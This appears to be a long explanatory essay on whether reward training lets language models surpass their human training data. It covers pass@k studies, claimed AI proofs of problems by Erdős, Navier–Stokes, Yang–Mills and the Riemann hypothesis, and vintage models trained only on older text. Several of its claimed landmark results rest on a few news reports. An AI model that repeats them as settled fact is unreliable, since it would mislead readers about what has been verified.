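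If two attempts out of eight are right, each of the two gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, each gets an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. When the model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time.

Language therefore differs from Go, where even two random players always produce a winner. A network that writes random tokens will never produce a valid proof. Pretraining on human text gets the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, as Patel told Sutton. It doesn't follow that human text limits how far the model can go from there, because the program that checks the final answer accepts a correct one even if a person would not have reached it the same way.

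The method usually also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the model as it was before this training. In the simplest version, with a penalty of strength β, the best possible result on a single problem gives each attempt a a new probability proportional to

P_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β),

where P_ref(a) is its probability under the reference model. With β = 0.1, a correct solution that had a probability of 0.001 would end up at about 96%. An attempt with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. On one problem considered alone, then, this training can only change the odds of things the model might already have written. But a network uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns from one problem can change what it does on others.

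### Solving a problem once in a thousand tries

To find out whether reward training adds abilities or only changes the odds, researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A solution with a probability of 0.001 per try appears at least once in about 63% of runs of 1,000 tries.

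Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On mathematics, code and problems with images, the reward-trained models did better than their base models when each had only one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. With enough tries, a base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could.

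An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that on each try, a base model has a 60% chance of solving each of 40 problems and a 1% chance of solving each of another 60. After training, it has a 95% chance on each of 70 problems but no longer solves the other 30. With one try per problem, the trained model solves about 67% of the problems and the base model 25%. With 100 tries, the trained model solves 70% and the base model 78%, and with 1,000 tries the base model solves nearly all of them. Training has made the model far more useful, but the model has lost some rare solutions. AlphaGo's reward-trained network seems to have lost variety in a similar way.

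When k is large, though, a model can solve some problems by guessing rather than reasoning. Answers in the American contest AIME, a popular source of test problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would "solve" 63% of the problems in 1,000 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest questions, and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for most of them. The code results showed the same pattern, and passing a set of tests for a program by luck is much harder than guessing a number. So guessing probably inflates some of the scores, but it doesn't fully explain their finding.

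The main reply came a month later from Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia. They suspected that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of problem. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. They periodically replaced the reference model with the current one, so that the penalty no longer tied the model to its starting point. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every try. The gains were largest where the original was weak, and some mathematics tests showed little or no gain at large k.

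This is decent evidence that the pattern Yue and colleagues found doesn't always hold, but it doesn't settle whether the new solutions were wholly absent before. If a solution has a probability of 0.001 on each try, there is a 77% chance that 256 tries will all miss it. Liu and colleagues also started from a model that its developers had already fine-tuned on reasoning written by a much larger model, rather than from a base model. Yue and colleagues had found that this kind of fine-tuning can itself extend what a model can solve.

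### Building new skills from old ones

Researchers have more control when they know exactly what a model has learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that rearrange or change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. They first taught a language model each function separately. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another, without showing it the definitions again.

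After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model could also handle longer chains than any it had trained on. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect, and fine-tuning on correct solutions to the pairs helped much less. The model had evidently learned how to chain functions, not just which answers to prefer. This compares well with the 34% that Abreu and colleagues got when they trained a model on text to combine facts from different sources, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

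In late 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew everything in the pretraining data. Reward training raised pass@128 on problems somewhat harder than those in pretraining, but did little for problems the models had already mastered or those far too hard for them. The models could apply a skill to a new kind of story problem only if pretraining had included some problems of that kind, but about 1% of the data was enough.

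In both experiments, reward training produced abilities that the models hadn't shown before, by extending or combining what they already knew. Most people also learn advanced mathematics by extending or combining what they know. Neither experiment shows a model inventing a basic operation that was missing from its training, and both used problems that are simple for a person with enough patience.

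### Whether better odds count as a new ability

If k can be arbitrarily large, success within k tries is a poor test of what a base model can already do. At a temperature of 1, a language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with enough tries it would write a proof of any provable theorem, as would a program that picks tokens at random. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network also gave some probability to every brilliant move it would later play, but it couldn't play Go well until it was trained by reward. Reward can therefore clearly add ability. The dispute is over how much it has added to language models, and the answer depends on how many tries we count.

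Making a model more reliable at each step can also greatly improve its chance of solving a long problem. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, so it solves the problem about once in 1,000 tries. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it solves the problem about 60% of the time. On a problem with 20 steps, the same training raises the chance from about one in a million to 36%. The original model could do each step, but it would almost never get all 20 right in one try. Small improvements in reliability can add up to take a model past what people manage, because people also make slips in long calculations.

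The difference matters most to someone who has a reliable way to check answers and a large budget. Suppose each try takes 10,000 tokens and a million tokens cost a dollar. Finding a solution with a probability of 0.001 would then cost about $10 on average. That is little to spend on an important theorem, and the base model may be the better choice if reward training has made unusual approaches rarer. At a probability of one in a billion, the same search would cost about $10 million, and training that raised the odds would be very valuable. Without a way to check answers, a thousand tries don't help because nobody can tell which one succeeded, so a doctor who asks for a diagnosis, for example, needs the first answer to be right.

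How training finds attempts worth reinforcing also matters. The basic method for language models resembles the middle stage of AlphaGo, where a network played games and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. That stage improved its play by about one amateur rank. AlphaGo Zero improved much further by using a search that regularly found better moves than the network would have chosen. A language model that only samples its own answers can find a better one only by chance. This may help explain why Yue and colleagues found so little that was new, although Go and mathematics differ in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

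### Rewards where no program can check the answer

Most work can't be checked against an answer key. An essay can be good in many ways, and the effects of business advice may take years to show. Yang and colleagues describe several substitutes for an exact check. Developers can train a second model to predict people's ratings, or ask a language model to judge answers against a list of criteria. They can also reward a model for being certain, for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on, or for achieving a visible result, such as a completed booking on a website.

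Rewarding the majority answer reinforces any mistake that most attempts share, much as the vote among chess players did. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit and the harder its errors are to notice.

A judge's errors do more harm on harder problems. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right only once in 1,000 tries, just 9% are, and training would mostly reinforce mistakes. A model being trained to go beyond human ability will rarely succeed at first, so it needs a more accurate judge than one learning routine work. But human judges are least reliable on such work, and Yang and colleagues note that people may need help from AI to find errors in work at or above expert level.

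The survey ranks training methods from L0 to L4 by how much work people still have to do during training. At L0, people judge each answer. At L1, they build something reusable, such as a model of their ratings. At L2, the reward no longer comes mainly from human evaluation, and at L3 the system also produces its own tasks and environments. L4 is an ideal in which the model, its rewards and its tasks all improve together. A higher level does not necessarily mean a more capable model. Even a system at L4 could get worse, because the part that sets tasks and the part that marks them may adapt to each other while performance on outside tests declines.

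In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025) doubt that removing people is even the quickest route. They list unsolved problems with systems that set their own tasks, including whether the tasks are correct and varied enough and whether the skills carry over elsewhere. They would rather build AI that does research with people, which they expect to be faster and safer. They may be right for now, but they argue for this without testing it.

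Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from the world. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a system that designs materials from measurements of their strength. To keep such a system useful, they suggest that a neural network should choose and combine these signals according to what the user wants, and that the network should be corrected over time using the user's satisfaction. This would still rely on human judgement, but people would be judging results they had experienced rather than proposals they had only read. Their judgement might still be wrong, since many people have been satisfied with treatments that did nothing.

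Simulations can make experience easier to get, and some makers of self-driving cars train their systems largely in simulated traffic. When the host mentioned this on the Sequoia Capital podcast, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulation whenever it failed to match real roads. Sutton thinks that any simulation is tiny compared with the world, and that a system should build its own and correct it from experience. Engineers would then no longer have to make the corrections, but the system would still need enough real experience to notice the simulation's errors.

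Real experience is often slow to gather. Oncologists, for example, have to wait years for five-year survival figures. A system that proposes cancer treatments also couldn't safely begin with random choices, as AlphaGo Zero did. In fields like this, a system has to get most of its skill from existing records and from problems a computer can check, and use the few trials it can run to choose among a small number of good candidates.

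## Whether discoveries by language models show that the limit has been passed

The clearest cases of language models discovering something new come from mathematics, partly because a computer can often check the proof. One early claim was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had found solutions other people had already worked out, which is useful when a paper has been forgotten but is not a new discovery.

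### The unit-distance conjecture

A much stronger case followed in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points in a plane. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a different distance in the grid. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, but only 4 at a distance of 1. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes the unit, you get about 8n pairs. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, and with a good choice for each n the number of pairs grows like

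n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement. The best upper bound that anyone has proved, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, there is an arrangement of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart.

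The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces them with larger number systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), a group of nine mathematicians, give a simplified version that goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a series of number systems in which each number has f different positions in the plane, with f growing without limit. Known theorems supply systems that stay well behaved as f grows, and in which one chosen prime, such as 101, splits into as many factors as possible.
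2. Combine those factors in many ways. A counting argument then yields a huge collection of numbers whose f positions all lie exactly one unit from the origin.
3. Gather the numbers, all with the same denominator, whose f positions all fall within a window of fixed size.
4. Plot only the first position of each. Whenever two of these numbers differ by a member of the collection from step 2, their points are one unit apart.

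The number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially with f. If there are at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs, with B larger than A, then the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the exponent log B / log A. For example, if A = 100 and B = 110, the exponent is about 1.02. In the worked example by Alon and colleagues, it exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026).

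People have checked this proof unusually well. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that one researcher ran the model and two others verified its answer. OpenAI then consulted outside specialists, including Daniel Litt, who soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. The model had produced the mathematics in one go, and people afterwards improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. There are also versions of the model's 18-page proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The one in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines and assumes two older theorems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions another with 1.2 million lines, mostly because it derives a deep background result from first principles.

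### Whether the proof joined old ideas or made new ones

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos about mathematics, distinguishes three ways in which an AI could solve an open problem. Grinding produces something like a thousand-page proof that works but explains nothing. Connecting means applying an idea from another field. Constructing means building a new theory to attack the problem. AGI Friday, which reports the distinction, gives the unit-distance proof as an example of connecting.

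The history of the ideas mostly supports this. Mathematicians had already used the same towers of number systems to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, and the counting argument resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new step was to let f grow. Sawin explains that this was easy to miss because enlarging the region of points in any single number system gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample of this general kind and failed. He had considered letting f grow, but thought of it as a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

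The nine disagree somewhat about how much credit the model deserves. Arul Shankar thinks it had "original ingenious ideas". He read the record of its reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort trying to refute a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. Wolf would not expect an obedient student to do that. Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample that generalised Erdős's own construction. To find it, he says, a good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously doubt the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory, and few people met all four conditions.

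Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found a counterexample, if they had looked for one, in about the time the nine spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. If she is right, the model did better than every individual who had worked on the problem over 80 years, but not better than mathematicians could have done together.

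Timothy Gowers, who at first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture, was relieved to learn that it had refuted it. He could imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. To make this more precise, he suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by something like

2^k + t,

where k is the number of bits of hints that an expert would need and t is the time the expert would then take to finish. "Look for a counterexample" is nominally a hint of one bit, though it was worth more here because people were so sure of the opposite. Gowers guesses, and calls it wild speculation, that the whole list of hints would be fairly short. A patient system can do without a short list by trying every possibility. For 20 bits there are about a million, but for 40 there are about a trillion, so patience alone soon stops being enough. He doesn't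 expect models to stop at short lists, though, and he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

The idea has also been useful to others. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Sendhil Mullainathan, whose team tested whether a network could find Newton's law, gave an assessment similar to that of the nine. Zhang Jiaxin reports in Science and Technology Daily that Mullainathan called the proof real conceptual progress, with some small new abstractions, but said it still combined ideas from the literature. That seems about right, since the proof goes beyond what any author in the corpus had written, mainly by joining things that different authors knew.

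### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

A single success doesn't show how often a system fails. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from its then-unreleased model Astra. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but it didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Ten solutions in 20 attempts would be a success rate of 50%, while ten in 2,000 would be 0.5%.

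In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to remove this uncertainty. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, all of them open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

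One of Astra's two solutions concerned colouring networks of points joined by lines so that no two joined points have the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite networks in which any finite part needs at most two colours once a few lines are deleted. They suspected that such a network could need infinitely many colours, even if the number of deletions required grew extremely slowly with the size of the part. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough.

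In further attempts with larger budgets and other settings, Astra solved three more, for five in total. One of them, from 1931, is to find how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two selections from the set have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be made as small as you like. The smallest fraction previously achieved was about 22%.

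Luck doesn't explain all of this, since Astra solved the colouring problem in all six attempts and another problem in all four, though it solved two others only once in three attempts. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and 63 of the 68 conjectures remained unsolved. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that mathematicians haven't yet digested the five proofs. Neither the colouring proof nor the proof about sums looks like constructing, since Bloom's first sketches describe the former as elementary and the latter as an argument from linear algebra.

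The score probably understates what Astra can do, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. But the score doesn't show whether Astra is better than mathematicians, because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve. A system that was no better than people overall, but failed on different problems, would do well on such a list. This is a real possibility, since Luo and colleagues found that the neuroscience questions that were hard for experts were mostly not the ones that were hard for models.

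The count of five was also soon out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single release in early October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many of these come with Lean proofs, but The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. As with the August results, the release doesn't include the model's failure rate or the cost of each success, so its results can't be compared with the 3% that Astra scored under a fixed budget.

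### Navier–Stokes and other famous problems

OpenAI's most prominent claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI reports that a system of AI agents found a case of this happening in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

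A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for one person. This is closer to competing with a whole research community than with a single mathematician. People also guided the work by giving groups of agents different versions of the problem, passing useful findings between groups, and supplying the agents' earlier solution to a related problem about fluids without friction.

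The strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had built breakdowns by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the force they needed was too rough for the official problem. The missing step was to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. In Sanderson's terms, the proof seems to fall between grinding and connecting.

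OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra write a Lean version, which took another 17 hours. But Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the one in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. There is also a dispute about what the result means. The official wording allows an outside force, but many experts think of the problem as one about a fluid with no outside force, and Scientific American reports that it isn't clear whether the method can work without one.

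In a paper posted on 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with AI models, claim a breakdown without any force. Nobody outside the team had checked the claim when the first reports appeared. On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. He chose the approach, but says that Claude then "far outpaced" him and that he doesn't yet fully understand its part of the argument.

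Reports disagree about how far anyone has verified the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. The same newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* says that nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. It also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as being 98 or 99% certain that the proof is correct. If he is right, the proof is a far greater achievement than the unit-distance proof, but it will be hard to say whether Claude connected old ideas or constructed new ones until someone can explain what Claude did.

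The best example of grinding is a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem has two parts, and OpenAI announced in October that a model had solved the first, showing that the theory rests on sound mathematics. Five physicists invited by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November after checking that its roughly one million lines of Lean stated the right problem. They said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't released. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof extends methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the second part, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far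 off".

There are good examples of grinding and connecting, but nobody has yet shown a clear case of constructing. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it may seem, because constructing is rare among human mathematicians too, and a new theory buried in a million lines of code could take years to recognise.

### Outside mathematics

The evidence is thinner where no program can check the answer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are a good measure because they depend on what people did, not on a judge's opinion of the argument. If the result holds up, it meets the standard of beating leading specialists at a particular skill. But a system can be extremely persuasive without having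 any new ideas, so the result is weak evidence about discovery.

A claimed discovery in biology shows how hard it can be to tell what a model contributed. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years, and that the group says it had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude used those findings, it may have contributed much less than the announcement suggested.

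*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the models have improved since. The pattern is still plausible, because an agent can run its code to find out whether it works but has no comparable test of whether an experiment answers an interesting question.

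### What came from text and what came from reward

None of these systems learned from human text alone. OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI says the model behind the unit-distance proof had no special training for mathematics, but calls it a reasoning model, which normally means it was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Many of the systems could also run programs and check their proofs, and some had budgets that no individual researcher could match.

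The number theory the model used presumably came from mathematicians' papers. Reward training may have led it to pursue an unpopular approach for so long, and a large amount of computation let it try many approaches. These are guesses, and a different combination of human writing, reward training and computation could have produced the same proof.

A better test would be to give a base model the same problems, tools and amount of computation as its reward-trained version. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computation, and repeating this with the base model would show how much reward training had added. If the base model also found the proof, training on text, combined with search, would be enough to find it. Failure would be weaker evidence, since the base model might know the necessary mathematics but not keep working towards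 an answer. Researchers would also need to know how much of the base model's training text was written by other AI systems.

The discoveries refute one version of the ceiling argument, which says that a system can't surpass the people whose writing it started from. They are consistent with the claim that a perfect predictor would write what people write. In 2025, a perfect predictor asked to continue a paper on the unit-distance problem would probably have tried to prove Erdős's conjecture, because most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove it. OpenAI's model spent most of its time trying to disprove it, which suggests that the model was no longer simply imitating people.

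## Models trained only on text from before a known discovery

The mathematicians who studied the unit-distance proof had to judge how much of it was new without being able to read all of the model's training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before a certain date, then testing whether it can make a discovery that people made later. These are called vintage language models, a term coined by the AI researcher Owain Evans.

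### The Einstein test

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed such a test as a way to recognise superintelligence. They wanted to know whether a machine could produce insights as disruptive as the theory of relativity. With two more authors, they published a fuller version in May 2026. It has four steps:

1. Developers submit the design of their system and the way they train it.
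2. Experts then choose a past discovery and assemble what people knew before it, leaving out everything later.
3. The testers tell the system which problem scientists of the time were stuck on, without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter.
4. The system can ask for experiments, and the experts supply the results of any that people could have done at the time.

The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it. A pass wouldn't show that reading is enough, because the system could have learned the decisive fact from an experiment it asked for in the fourth step.

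In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. No model trained only on historical text is yet strong enough to make a serious attempt.

### What talkie can do

The best-known vintage model so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 and described in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose this cutoff because US copyright has expired on works published before then.

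One test of how well talkie anticipates the future measured its loss, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Even a rise of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less likely.

But this measure depends on vocabulary as well as foresight. A model could assign a high probability to people landing on the Moon and still assign a low probability to the name Armstrong. A more informative test would give the model a true and a false description of each event, with the same names and style, and check which it rates as more probable, much as the neuroscience test did with abstracts.

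The forecasts talkie writes are not impressive. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes its description of 2026, in which steamships connect London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The description looks more like typical Victorian futurism than a forecast from 1930, as the ceiling argument would predict. Asked about a second world war, talkie wrote that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away," but also that a spark could set Europe alight at any moment. Many people in 1930 would have agreed with both claims.

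Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They showed vintage models a few Python functions as examples, then gave them 100 tries at each problem in a standard test. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which contains a great deal of code. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with scale, and every correct solution they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

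In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding line and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. The line contains two plus signs and the model changed the right one, which supports their interpretation. However, a model that copied the example with random small changes would also sometimes make the right change, and this model had 100 tries. Counting how often it made the right change, compared with other single-character changes, would help decide between these explanations.

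### A good ear for the period, but not much knowledge

A vintage model can fail to make a discovery because it lacks insight or because it is a weak model. To separate these explanations, Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and number skills. The rest of the gap may come from poor scans and differences in what the two corpora cover.

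*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. When models were given period text and several possible answers, the base version of talkie assigned better probabilities to the answers than any other model in the comparison. But when models had to write their own answers to questions of knowledge, the version of talkie trained for conversation scored 22.6%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model, scored 98.2%. So talkie has learned how people wrote in the period much better than it can state what they knew. If a model can't reliably state the physics known in 1930, its failure to discover the physics of 1936 is very weak evidence that models can't go beyond their training data.

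Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at about the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but they don't seem to have released it yet. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla has aimed more directly at the discoveries themselves. For his Machina Mirabilis project, he trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then trained it further on old physics books and by reinforcement learning. The prompts describe observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain. Hla's model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists the photoelectric effect, the light given off by hot objects, and radioactive decay.

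The photoelectric effect is the release of electrons from a metal when light shines on it. If light were only a wave, brighter light should throw the electrons out faster. In fact it releases more of them at the same maximum speed, and only light of a higher frequency makes them faster. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate portions, each with an energy proportional to its frequency:

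E_max = hν − W,

where E_max is the greatest energy an electron can leave with, h is Planck's constant, ν is the frequency and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal.

Machina Mirabilis came closest when it suggested that light arrives in separate pulses. This is perhaps less close to Einstein's explanation than it sounds. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, and writers discussed his view at length over the next two centuries, so the idea appeared many times in the model's training text. Einstein's new contribution was the link between energy and frequency. Without it, separate pulses don't explain why the colour of the light matters and its brightness doesn't.

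The experiment also depended heavily on its prompts. The clearest measurements showing that brightness doesn't affect the electrons' speed date from 1902, so a model trained on text from before 1900 has to be told about them. That is fair, since Einstein had read about them too. But a physicist in 1900 knew of many puzzles, most of which had ordinary explanations. If a thousand seemed equally promising, telling the model which one to think about gives it about 10 bits of information, and telling it that the old physics fails on that one gives it more.

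Hla has also made a model with a later cutoff, *GPT-1905*, whose training text includes Planck's early work on the quantum and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not Einstein's papers of 1905. Comparing the two models could show how much those last five years of physics help. But the later model also had nearly twice as much text, about 40 billion tokens, so it might give better answers just because it was trained on more text.

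All these models are weak by any modern standard. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% |
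| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 51.6% |

Some of the questions are about things that didn't exist in 1900, and all are in modern English, so these scores understate what the older models know. Still, the base model behind Machina Mirabilis did no better than chance at school science, so it was very unlikely to rediscover quantum theory.

### How later knowledge gets in

Vintage models are only useful if their training data contains nothing from after the cutoff, and this is hard to guarantee. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though it wrote that a second war was unlikely. So a model's answer about a later event doesn't reliably show whether its training data included that event.

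Much of the leakage comes from old books. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and a library may have entered the wrong date in its catalogue. Luo and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM, removed library stamps, donors' names, web addresses and editors' credits from their 54 billion tokens. They note that another vintage model, TimeCapsuleLLM, sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google". Hla acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that his standard base model's training text included some material from after 1900, and he made a separate series of models without it.

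The number of modern passages that leak into the training data matters less than whether any of them concern the discovery. A stray web address does no harm to a test about relativity, but a single footnote that explains relativity could ruin it. A filter that removes 99.9% of modern passages may well leave such a footnote in.

Older scanning software garbles historical text so badly that, for the same amount of computation, models learned only 30% as efficiently from it as from copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software based on AI models reads the pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts, which may include the discovery the model is being tested on.

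Later knowledge can also enter during post-training. To make talkie follow instructions, its developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and they admit that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. After this training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, taking its example answers from historical documents and allowing only words that occur in the source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, though people then checked them.

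The risk of leaking modern knowledge is greater when training rewards scientific answers. A judge who knows modern physics will tend to prefer answers that lean towards it. Each verdict of good or bad can carry up to 1 bit of information, so a few thousand verdicts could in principle convey a paragraph of the answer. The model might end up with ideas it would never have reached alone, even if no judge wrote down any modern physics.

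### Judges who know the answer

People who read the answers may also see what they hope to see. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers about light, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of containing a phrase that happens to sound like quantum theory. The chance that at least one answer contains such a phrase is 86%. Someone who picked out that answer would have done the most important step themselves, which was to recognise which of the 1,000 ideas was right.

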